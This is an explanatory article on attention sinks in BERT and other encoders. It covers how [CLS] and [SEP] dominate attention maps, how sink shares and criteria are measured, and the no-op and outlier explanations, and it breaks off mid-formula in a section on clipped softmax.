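# Attention sinks in encoder transformers: how [CLS] and [SEP] distort attention maps, and how to read the maps despite them

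## What an encoder's attention map shows

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention inside a transformer although it carries little information. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and attention is the step in which they move information from one position in a text to another. Researchers often plot this step as an attention map, hoping to see which words a model relates to each other. In many maps from BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, the darkest marks fall on [CLS] and [SEP], two tokens that the software adds to the input. Some patterns in these maps look like findings about language but result from the arithmetic used to compute attention.

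### Tokens, layers and heads

BERT splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word stays whole, while "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". For each token, the model adds up three learned vectors (lists of numbers, 768 long in the base-sized model): one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the half of the input it appears in. These sums then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and returns one vector per token, so the seventh vector still belongs to the seventh token after the last layer, though by then it also contains a lot of information from other tokens.

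Every layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the BERT model in a base version with 12 layers of 12 heads and a large version with 24 layers of 16. One sentence therefore yields 144 attention maps in the base model and 384 in the large one. A map printed in a paper is one that somebody chose from this set.

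The computation inside a head goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, which introduced the transformer. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. To update token $i$, here the query token, the head compares $q_i$ with the key vector of every token $j$ in the input, the key tokens. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

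$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in base BERT. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

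The weights decide how much of each value vector goes into the head's output:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the input vector $x_i$. A normalisation step rescales the sum. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds its output in the same way. Researchers use the term residual stream for the vector that collects these additions as it passes through the layers.

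An attention map contains the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the value vectors, so a heavy weight on a token with a short value vector may contribute less than a light weight on a token with a long one. The map also covers only the update that attention adds to $x_i$. The old content of $x_i$ goes on to the next layer regardless of the weights.

### Why a row cannot be empty

An attention map has one row for each query token and one column for each key token. Because the softmax divides every term by the sum of all the terms, each row sums to exactly 1:

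$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

If a query token's scaled scores against four key tokens are 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1. Dividing each by the total gives attention weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, rounded to two places. Subtracting 10 from every score, so that the query matches all four keys badly, leaves these weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights in a row therefore sum to 1 even when the query matches no key well.

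A head therefore cannot attend to nothing. It can spread its weight evenly and output the average of all the value vectors, or it can put the weight on tokens with small value vectors and leave the query token almost unchanged (the "no-op"). A reader cannot tell from the weights alone whether a head is transferring something useful or just placing weight that had to go somewhere.

Unlike a row, a column can have any sum between 0 and $n$. Because each of the $n$ rows sums to 1, the column sums must total $n$, so an increase in one column's sum means a decrease elsewhere.

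### What BERT reads and what it learned to do

BERT can take one text or two. For a pair, the layout is

[CLS] first text [SEP] second text [SEP]

and for a single text it is [CLS] text [SEP]. [CLS] stands for "classification" and [SEP] for "separator". A third special token, [MASK], takes the place of hidden words. The two texts need not be sentences in the grammatical sense: in pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw text, they were spans of running text that together came to at most 512 tokens.

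In one of the two pretraining tasks, masked-word prediction, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every picked token because [MASK] never appears when people later use the model on ordinary text. And because the input doesn't mark which of the visible tokens must be predicted, the model has to keep a usable representation of every one.

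Next-sentence prediction trains a model to tell whether the second of two texts followed the first in the source document. In half of the examples it did, and in the other half it came from a random place in the corpus. A classifier predicted the answer from the final vector at [CLS], and the finished model was right 97% to 98% of the time.

The final vector at [CLS] must contain enough information to answer the next-sentence question, but neither pretraining task uses the final vector at [SEP]. The model doesn't need [SEP] to locate the boundary between the two halves of the input either, because each token already carries a segment embedding that identifies its half. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) points out that both special tokens are present in every input and are never masked.

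People sometimes plot the [CLS] row on its own to summarize which words matter in a sentence. This is weak evidence if the model has only been pretrained. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, a second, shorter round of training on a particular task.

### Heatmaps and line drawings

Most published attention maps take one of two forms. One is the heatmap, which shows the table of weights directly, with the tokens along both axes and a colour for each weight. The heatmaps in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) use darker cells for greater weights. Other papers reverse the scale, so that a sink appears as a bright line on a dark background. The colour bar therefore needs checking first.

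Here is a small map for the input "[CLS] the river froze [SEP]". The numbers are invented, though the general shape is common in BERT.

| Query token ↓ / key token → | [CLS] | the | river | froze | [SEP] | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| river | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
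| froze | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Column sum | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 3.47 | 5.00 |

A row shows where one token's update came from. In the row for "froze", a quarter of the weight goes to "river", its subject, and almost two thirds to [SEP]. A column shows which tokens attended to a given token. The "river" column has two sizeable entries, from "the" and "froze", and very little else, which a head that attends somewhat to nouns might produce. Every query token puts most of its weight on [SEP], so the [SEP] column appears as a vertical stripe in a heatmap and provides little information about any particular word.

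Some plotting scripts put the query tokens on the horizontal axis instead of the vertical one. If the labels are unclear, the reader can sum the weights in each row and column. Each query token's weights always add up to 1, so if every column sums to 1 and the rows don't, the query tokens are on the horizontal axis.

The line drawing lists the tokens twice, in two columns, and joins them with lines. BertViz, which Vig (2019) presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, puts the query tokens on the left and the key tokens on the right, and draws heavier lines for greater weights. Clark and colleagues use darker lines for greater weights and note that some weights are too low for their lines to be visible. Each row of the table corresponds to the lines leaving one token on the left, and each column to the lines arriving at one token on the right. BertViz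 can also show only the lines of a selected token, or only those that run from the first text to the second.

A line view is useful for following individual tokens to their targets, and a heatmap for seeing a whole pattern at once. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of language models on non-language tasks, used both on BERT for these purposes. The same head looks quite different in the two views. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's heatmaps into vertical, diagonal, mixed vertical and diagonal, block, and a remaining group with no fixed shape, which they thought was the most likely to contain linguistic structure. Vig's work and *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), by Vig and Belinkov, show the corresponding shapes in line drawings.

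| Where the attention goes | In a heatmap | In a line drawing |
|---|---|---|
| To the token itself | The main diagonal | Level lines straight across |
| To the previous or next token | A line beside the diagonal | Parallel slanting lines |
| To one token, from everywhere | A vertical stripe | A fan closing on one point |
| To tokens of the same text | Two blocks on the diagonal | Two separate bundles |
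| To tokens of the other text | Two blocks off the diagonal | A cross-hatch |

An input with two texts has two [SEP] tokens, so the attention to [SEP] may split into two stripes, neither of which looks extreme by itself.

The tokeniser split about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data, so they merged the pieces of each word before analysing the maps. They added the columns of a split word, because attention to any piece is attention to the word, and averaged its rows, so that the merged row still summed to 1.

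An attention map's column labels stay the same from layer to layer, but the vectors they refer to change. In the first layer, the column labeled "river" refers to a vector built from that word, its position and the input segment it belongs to. In the eighth layer, it refers to the vector at the same position after seven layers have mixed in information from other positions.

### Encoders and decoders

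An encoder here means a transformer, such as BERT, in which every token can attend to all the others, both before and after it. Models in the GPT and Llama families are decoders. They write text from left to right, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The original transformer combined an encoder and a decoder for translation. Devlin and colleagues made base BERT the same size as the first GPT model so that the two could be compared, and describe their architectures as nearly identical apart from GPT's restriction on attention.

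Decoders use a causal mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, and since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, those tokens get no weight. The upper right triangle of a decoder's map is therefore empty. Each row still sums to 1, but rows nearer the top have fewer cells to divide the weight among. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head.

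This makes the first token special, whatever that token is, because it is the only one that every token in the input can see. Each later token is hidden from those before it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, argue that decoders use the first few tokens as sinks because of this visibility. The same visibility also changes the baseline for column averages. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over everything a token can see, in an input of 128 tokens. In an encoder, each column then averages 1/128, or 0.8%. In a decoder, the first column averages $(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/128)/128$, about 4.2%, more than five times as much, even though the head has no preference for the first token.

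In an encoder, every token can attend to every other, so a heavy column reflects something the model learned about that token or position, and a sink can form anywhere in the sequence. BERT's layout puts [CLS] at the start and [SEP] in the middle and at the end. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied three newer models that also attend in both directions but generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. They found sinks at the beginning, in the middle and towards the end of the sequence. In one of the models, LLaDA-8B, sinks consistently formed on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens. Some of the sinks moved from step to step as the text filled in, which cannot happen in BERT because it processes an input in a single pass.

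### Where the name comes from

Researchers described attention sinks in encoders before the term existed. In 2019 Clark and colleagues reported that more than half of BERT's attention in some layers goes to [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues traced the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps almost entirely to [CLS] and [SEP], rather than to the linguistic features they had expected. In the same year Vig and Belinkov found that the decoder GPT-2 directed 57% of its attention to the first token on average. They called this "null attention" and filtered it out of their analysis. Xiao and colleagues coined "attention sink" in 2023 for decoder models such as Llama-2, whose predictions collapsed on long texts once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, applies the term to [CLS] and [SEP] in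 BERT, but counts a token as a sink only if it both receives high attention and contributes little. Much of the work on BERT predates the term, so a search for "attention sink" will miss it.

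## Measuring how much attention the special tokens take

A vertical stripe in a heatmap shows that one head favoured one token on one input. Measuring how much of BERT's attention goes to [CLS] and [SEP] in general requires calculating each head's share over many inputs. That share depends on how long the inputs are and how often each special token occurs in them, so published percentages may not be comparable.

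### From a map to a share

The researcher first picks a set $S$ of candidate tokens, for instance [CLS] and every [SEP]. The sink mass of a query token $i$ is the part of its attention that goes to this set. Averaging it over all $n$ rows gives one figure for the whole map:

$$m_i = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

The rest of each row, $1 - m_i$, is the content mass. Averaging $M$ over many inputs gives one value per head, or 144 for base BERT, and averaging the 12 heads in each layer gives one value per layer.

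The baseline for these figures is the share the set $S$ would get if a head spread its attention evenly over all $n$ tokens, which is $|S|/n$, where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. In the invented map of "the river froze", the [SEP] column sums to 3.47 over five rows, an average of 0.69, and the [CLS] column averages 0.10. Together the two tokens get 79% of the attention, about twice the 40% they would get from an even spread.

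The figure also depends on which rows are averaged. Averaging only the rows of the three words in that map lowers it from 79% to 71%, because this leaves out the [SEP] row, which puts almost all its weight on [SEP] itself. In an input of 128 tokens, the rows of the special tokens hardly affect the average. Padding can distort the average more. Software that processes several texts at once fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The model can't attend to these tokens, but it still computes a row of weights for each, so the researcher has to drop those rows before averaging.

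A layer average can also hide differences between its heads. A layer with an average sink mass of 0.5 may have twelve heads at 0.5, or six at 0.9 and six at 0.1. In the second case, half of the heads have maps that show plenty of structure between words. Reporting each head's sink mass alongside the layer average is safer.

The length of the input affects both the baseline and the share itself. Suppose a head always gives each of the two [SEP] tokens a scaled score 4.14 higher than every other token. The exponential of 4.14 is about 63, so in an input of 128 tokens the two [SEP] tokens get $2 \times 63 / (2 \times 63 + 126)$, or half of the attention. With 512 tokens they get 20%, and with 20 tokens 87%. Real scores vary with the text, but a sink mass measured on short sentences still may not hold for long documents, even in the same head.

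### BERT on English text

Clark and colleagues measured base BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment was at most 128 tokens long and contained two consecutive paragraphs, in the usual layout for a pair of texts. They masked no words and computed each head's average attention to [CLS], to [SEP], and to full stops and commas.

Early heads often attend to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. These tokens often take more than half of a head's attention, and in layers 6 to 10, [SEP] alone receives over half of all attention. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give two [SEP] tokens 1/64 of it, or about 1.6%, so they receive more than 32 times their even share. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5. A separate gradient test found that changing this attention starts to have little effect on the output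 at the same layer. Uncased BERT shows a similar pattern, so Clark and colleagues doubt that it is an accident of one training run.

The result for punctuation is harder to judge, because full stops and commas are among the most common tokens in the data. If a segment of 128 tokens has five full stops and seven commas, their even share is 9.4%, six times that of [SEP]. A head that puts 30% of its attention on punctuation gives it about three times its even share, while 30% on [SEP] would be 19 times its even share. Comparing percentages between groups of tokens therefore requires knowing how many tokens each group contains.

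Some heads in the same layers attend mostly to a neighboring token instead. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, and five that put more than half on the next token, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6. Three of these nine heads are in layers 6 to 10, where the average attention to [SEP] is highest. The main feature of these three heads' maps is a line beside the diagonal, not the strong [SEP] stripe that the layer average would suggest.

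Clark and colleagues also measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 when a query token puts all its weight on one token, and $\ln n$ when it spreads the weight evenly over $n$ tokens, which is 4.85 for 128 tokens. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, have high entropy and typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] has an average entropy of 3.89, about the same as an even spread over 49 tokens. Entropy alone can't detect a sink, because a head that always attends to the previous token has the same low entropy as one that always attends to [SEP].

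Fine-tuning changes attention to the special tokens less than one might expect. Kovaleva and colleagues examined BERT after fine-tuning on several language tasks and found that earlier layers still favoured [CLS] and later ones [SEP] in every task. The last two layers changed the most in nearly every task. Some heads began to attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations, but the weights on these words remained negligible next to those on the special tokens. The [SEP] weights were larger in the sentiment task than in the others, which Kovaleva and colleagues attributed to its use of single texts, which have one [SEP] instead of two. Comparing [SEP] weights across tasks can therefore mislead, because the weight on each [SEP] can rise even if the head's total attention to [SEP] stays the same.

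### Formal criteria for a sink

The shares above measure attention to tokens the researcher picked in advance. A formal criterion identifies sinks from the attention weights, which is useful when a model's sinks may be ordinary words or punctuation.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, count a token $j$ as a sink if enough query tokens give it a large enough weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\alpha_{ij} \ge t\right] \ge \gamma$$

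The bracket is 1 when the weight is at least the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Ruscio and colleagues typically set $t$ to the 90th percentile of the attention weights and $\gamma$ to between 0.3 and 0.5. A sink is then a token whose weight is in the top tenth for at least 30% to 50% of the query tokens.

Counting query tokens can distinguish attention patterns that have the same average weight. An average of 0.3 can mean that every query token puts 0.3 of its attention on the special token, or that 30% of them put all their attention there and the rest put none. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, only the first case counts as a sink.

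The percentile ranks the weights without regard to their size, so tokens can count as sinks even when attention is nearly even. Suppose that in a map of 128 tokens, 13 tokens each receive 0.90% from every query token and the other 115 receive 0.77%. The 13 heavier columns contain just over a tenth of all the weights, so the 90th percentile is 0.90% and all 13 tokens count as sinks. Yet the even share is 0.78%, and no stripe would be visible in the heatmap. In a perfectly even map, every weight equals the 90th percentile, so every token qualifies.

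The criterion works better on short inputs. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the [CLS] and [SEP] columns make up a tenth of the map, so two strong sinks fill the top tenth of weights. In a map of 128 tokens, two [SEP] columns make up only 1.6% of the map, and the rest of the top tenth consists of the largest of the faint weights. Leaving ties aside, up to 42 of the 128 tokens could then count as sinks with $\gamma$ at 0.3. Ruscio and colleagues used sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. For longer inputs, the criterion needs a minimum weight as well as a percentile.

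The survey by Su and colleagues gives a different criterion. It adds up the attention that each token receives and compares the total with the mean total $\mu$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} > \tau \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}$$

The survey describes $\tau$ as a large value and gives 1,000 as an example from earlier work. The $n$ column sums of a map always total $n$, so their mean, $\mu$, is 1 in every model that uses the standard softmax, and the criterion reduces to whether a column sum exceeds $\tau$. No column sum can be larger than $n$, and BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, so the criterion can never identify a sink in BERT when $\tau$ is 1,000.

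*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of decoders, uses the same formula with the same threshold of 1,000. It applies that threshold to find extreme values in a model's activations (the numbers passed between layers), its learned weights and its attention. The threshold makes sense for activations, which have no comparable upper limit and in LLaMA2-7B sometimes reach a thousand times the average. For attention, a token can pass it only if the input has more than 1,000 tokens. Even with 4,096 tokens, the longest input LLaMA2-7B was built for, a token would need an average weight above 24%. An and colleagues report that attention to their outlier tokens varied between 20% and 95% across heads and tokens, and a token at 20% would pass only in an input of more than 5,000 tokens. A threshold of 1,000 therefore can't separate sinks from other tokens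 across that whole range.

A lower multiple works for BERT, but its meaning depends on the input's length. The table shows the average weight that a token must exceed.

| Input length | Largest possible column sum | Average weight needed at $\tau = 10$ | Average weight needed at $\tau = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 7.8% | Impossible |
| 512 | 512 | 2.0% | Impossible |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.2% | 24.4% |

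Because the mean column sum is 1, a token's column sum is also the ratio of its average weight to its even share. If two [SEP] tokens receive half of the attention in equal parts in a map of 128 tokens, each has a column sum of 32, the same factor as dividing one half by 1/64 gave. Readers can apply whatever multiple they prefer if a paper reports the average weight and the input length.

Neither formula tests whether a token contributes little, which Su and colleagues consider essential to a sink. A token that many others attend to for good reason, such as the only noun in a short sentence, could pass both. Confirming that a token is a sink therefore takes other evidence.

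### How the figures vary between models

Ruscio and colleagues measured sinks in two encoders, BERT-base and the 24-layer multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa-large. For these figures they used a subset of 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles about science, mathematics and medicine, and selected the sinks with a percentile threshold of 0.8 instead of by name. They call the result sink concentration.

| Layers, counted from 0 | BERT-base | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
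|---|---|---|
| First layer | 32.07% | 28.19% |
| Layers 0–3 | 51.10% | 51.06% |
| Layers 5–9 | 71.73% | 75.06% |
| Layer 11 onwards | 77.20% | 73.11% |
| Final layer | 77.20% | 44.39% |

Both models start low and rise, but XLM-RoBERTa peaks at 85.22% in layer 21 and then drops sharply in its final layer. Layers 5 to 9 are the middle of BERT but fall in the first half of XLM-RoBERTa, so the rows cover different parts of the two models. Ruscio and colleagues also report that the favoured token in BERT changes from [CLS] in the early layers to [SEP] in the middle ones, as Clark and colleagues found. They report the same change in XLM-RoBERTa, from its start token to its end token.

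The percentages are not comparable with those of Clark and colleagues. If sink concentration is the share of attention above the 80th percentile, a head that spread its weight almost evenly would score about 20%, so the first-layer figures of 32% and 28% are only slightly higher than an even spread would give. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the concentration by 23.9 percentage points in the decoder Mistral-7B and by 18.8 in Gemma-7B.

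Ruscio and colleagues contrast the low first-layer figures of the encoders with the 80% to 90% they consider typical of decoders. Their own decoder results vary more. The first-layer figure is 86.95% for Mistral-7B, 61.46% for Gemma-7B and 35.23% for Phi-2, which is close to BERT's. A weak first-layer sink is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is an encoder.

### BERT trained on program code

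Attention to the special tokens may depend on the training data as well as the architecture. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a base-sized BERT from scratch on Java programs with the comments removed, then repeated much of the analysis by Clark and colleagues. The model reached 87% accuracy at predicting masked tokens and 95% at next-sentence prediction, with lines of code in place of sentences. Its average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10 across the layers, compared with the range of 0 to 0.6 that Sharma and colleagues give for English. [SEP] received more attention than [CLS] in every layer, including the early layers, where English BERT prefers [CLS].

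Part of the gap could come from their averaging, which divided the total attention to a special token by the number of times it occurred. If Clark and colleagues counted the two [SEP] tokens of a text together, the division would at most halve the figure for [SEP], from 0.6 to 0.3. The division can't explain a drop to 0.10, and it leaves [CLS] unchanged, because [CLS] occurs only once in an input.

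Sharma and colleagues describe adding up the attention from all the other tokens but don't mention dividing by the number of those tokens, which matters more for what the figures mean. Without that division, an even spread would give [CLS] a value of about 1, and 0.10 would mean that [CLS] gets very little attention. With the division, 0.10 in an input of 128 tokens is nearly 13 times the even share, which is a weaker sink than in English but still a clear one. They seem more likely to have divided, since the English figures they compare theirs with are averages of this kind.

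Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model attends mainly to identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes), which receive 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers, and to separators such as semicolons and braces. These percentages must be totals for all identifiers in a program, because four identifiers averaging 30% each would exceed the 100% available in a row. Sharma and colleagues also mention that identifiers and separators are the most frequent tokens in code. If 40% of a program's tokens are identifiers, they would receive 40% of the attention if the model attended to all tokens equally. The comparison with [CLS] is therefore between a large group of tokens and a single one, and doesn't show that the model prefers identifiers.

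Sharma and colleagues also infer from the low attention to [CLS] that its vector captures the program poorly. But this attention is in the [CLS] column of the map, and the information that [CLS] collects from other tokens depends on its row. [CLS] can therefore collect a lot from the rest of the input even if no other token attends to it. The researchers did find that identifier vectors worked better than the [CLS] vector for detecting duplicate code, which is much better evidence for their point than the attention figures.

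The special tokens probably receive less attention in the Java model than in BERT, though it is hard to say how much less or why. The reason could be the nature of code or the amount of training, since the Java model learned from about 165,000 records and BERT from 3.3 billion tokens. Su and colleagues report that in decoders, sinks appear only after enough training on enough data. Training the same model on an equally small sample of English would help separate the two explanations.

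### Newer encoders

The encoder figures above come from models with learned absolute position embeddings, which are vectors that BERT adds to its input. Three more recent text encoders, ModernBERT, NeoBERT and EuroBERT, use rotary embeddings instead, which mark position by rotating the query and key vectors. Ruscio and colleagues theorize that sinks serve as fixed reference points for the other tokens, and argue that the type of position embedding influences where sinks form. However, both of their encoders use absolute embeddings, so their comparison with decoders can't separate the effect of the embeddings from the effect of attending in both directions. Because the newer encoders use a different type of embedding, BERT's percentages are a poor guide to them.

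The measuring procedure stays the same, except for one adjustment for ModernBERT. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, so in a long text most query tokens can't attend to [CLS]. The even share in those layers has to be computed row by row, from the number of tokens each query token can attend to. Otherwise, a low average for [CLS] might only reflect the size of the window.

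## Why the sinks form

The most widely discussed explanation for sinks is the no-op account, in which a head with nothing useful to add to a token puts its attention on a sink with a small value vector. The evidence for this in BERT is good but mostly indirect. In other accounts the sink has a more active role, such as storing information or serving as a fixed point of comparison, but much of the evidence for them comes from decoders.

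### A head with nothing to add

Suppose a head links objects to their verbs. In "the dog chased the cat", it can pass information from "chased" to "cat", but it has nothing useful to pass to "the". If the attention weight in the row for "the" spreads over the words, the head adds an unhelpful mixture of their value vectors to that token's representation, which then feeds into later layers.

Training can shrink such an unwanted output by moving attention to a token with a small value vector. Write $z_{ij}$ for the scaled score between query token $i$ and key token $j$, $L$ for the loss (the prediction error that training reduces), and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $o_i$. The loss then responds to a change in the score as follows:

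$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\, g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)$$

If a smaller output would lower the loss, $g_i \cdot o_i$ is positive. For a key token whose value vector is close to zero, the right-hand side is then about $-\alpha_{ij}\, g_i \cdot o_i$. This is negative, so a higher score for that token lowers the loss, and training raises the score. This gradient shrinks as the output approaches zero.

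A token makes a good sink for a head if it is present in every input and no other token depends on its value vector in that head. "Cat" is a poor sink because most inputs don't contain it and the head may need its value vector elsewhere. [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input and represent no text of their own. Full stops and commas nearly meet the same conditions, and Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT may treat them differently because they are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

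The no-op is never complete. If the sink receives a share $s$ of the attention and has a value vector of zero, the head still outputs $1 - s$ times the weighted average of the other value vectors. A share of 0.5 leaves half of that average, and a share of 0.99 leaves 1%.

### How large a score gap a sink needs

Reaching a high share requires a large difference in scores. Take an input of $n$ tokens with one sink, and suppose that all the other tokens have the same scaled score. If the sink's score is higher by $\Delta$, the softmax gives it the share

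$$s = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

Solving for $\Delta$ gives the gap that a share of $s$ requires:

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{s\,(n-1)}{1-s}$$

| Sink share $s$ | Gap for $n = 128$ | Gap for $n = 512$ | Gap in the unscaled dot product, $n = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 76 |
| 0.999 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 94 |

The last column is the gap multiplied by 8, the square root of the number of dimensions in each query and key vector in base BERT. If the vectors had independent components with variance 1, a gap of 9.4 would be more than nine standard deviations of the scaled score, so training must shape the query and key vectors to produce a strong sink.

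When the sink's share is already high, cutting the remaining weight to a tenth requires increasing the gap by about 2.3 ($\ln 10$). No finite gap makes the remaining weight exactly zero. For $k$ equally strong sinks, the gap is $\ln\big(s(n-k)/(k(1-s))\big)$, which gives the 4.14 in the earlier example with two [SEP] tokens.

Ruscio and colleagues found that the sink tokens' keys in BERT are, on average, about half as long as the average key, so their high attention scores must come from the keys' direction, not their length.

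### Evidence from BERT's heads

Clark and colleagues proposed the no-op account for BERT after looking at individual heads. In the tenth head of layer 8, objects attend to their verbs. On grammatically annotated newspaper text, the head picked the correct verb for 86.8% of objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head, as the no-op account predicts when a head's function doesn't apply to most words. However, the observation about [SEP] comes from inspecting example maps, and Clark and colleagues offer the no-op account as speculation.

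Their gradient test provides broader evidence. They calculated how strongly BERT's loss on masked-word prediction responds to each attention weight. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, this response has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to attention to [SEP] is small if the value vector of [SEP] is short or points in a direction that barely affects the loss. In BERT, this gradient becomes very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high. Clark and colleagues conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's output.

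The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in one attention weight while the rest of the row stays fixed, but the weights in a row must sum to 1. Moving a little weight from [SEP] to a word $k$ changes the loss at the rate $g_i \cdot (v_k - v_{\text{SEP}})$, which can be large even when the gradient for [SEP] is zero. The test therefore shows that [SEP] contributes little to masked-word prediction, but not that BERT would work as well if the weight on [SEP] went to the words instead.

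*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a similar head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a decoder. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which plays a similar role to [CLS]. In the paper's example, the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

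### From no-ops to outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) arrived at the no-op account in *Quantizable Transformers* while working on a practical problem with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and computation to run. With 8 bits, there are only 256 levels, so a few extreme values force the levels far apart and the ordinary values lose precision. Transformers often produce such outliers in their activations.

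Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned base BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean as outliers. In the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, over 97% of the outliers were at [SEP], full stops and commas. They occurred in only seven of the 768 dimensions. In the head that the researchers associate with the most affected of these dimensions, almost all the attention often went to these same tokens, whose value vectors were small. For other inputs, some of the attention went to words, so the head updated some tokens and left others nearly unchanged.

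The link they draw between a dimension and a head is loose. They assigned dimension 180 to the third head because each head produces a block of 64 numbers, and the third block covers positions 128 to 191. But the matrices that compute queries, keys and values use all 768 input dimensions, so an outlier in dimension 180 can affect every head. The attention pattern they found in the third head doesn't depend on this assignment.

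Bondarenko and colleagues propose a causal chain from no-ops to outliers, which they call a hypothesis:

1. To leave a token unchanged, some heads put most of their attention on common tokens with little content and small value vectors.
2. Bringing the remaining weights close to zero requires a large gap between the scores.
3. The normalisation step between layers compresses large values, so the feed-forward network in the previous layer has to produce extreme ones to create that gap.
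4. Because the softmax never outputs an exact zero, the gradient never quite vanishes, and the outliers keep growing as training continues.

The third step is easier to see with numbers. Normalisation rescales the 768 components of a token's vector to a standard deviation of 1. If one component is 10 and the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the large component becomes about 9.4. If it is 100 instead, it becomes only 26.7, and no starting value could bring it above 27.7. A small further increase in the normalised value can therefore require a very large increase before normalisation.

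### Retraining BERT with exact zeros

To test the hypothesis, Bondarenko and colleagues changed the softmax and trained base BERT again on masked-word prediction, with inputs of at most 128 tokens. Their clipped softmax stretches each attention weight $p$ and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$p' = \text{clip}\big((b - a)\,p + a,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad a \le 0,\; b \ge 1$$

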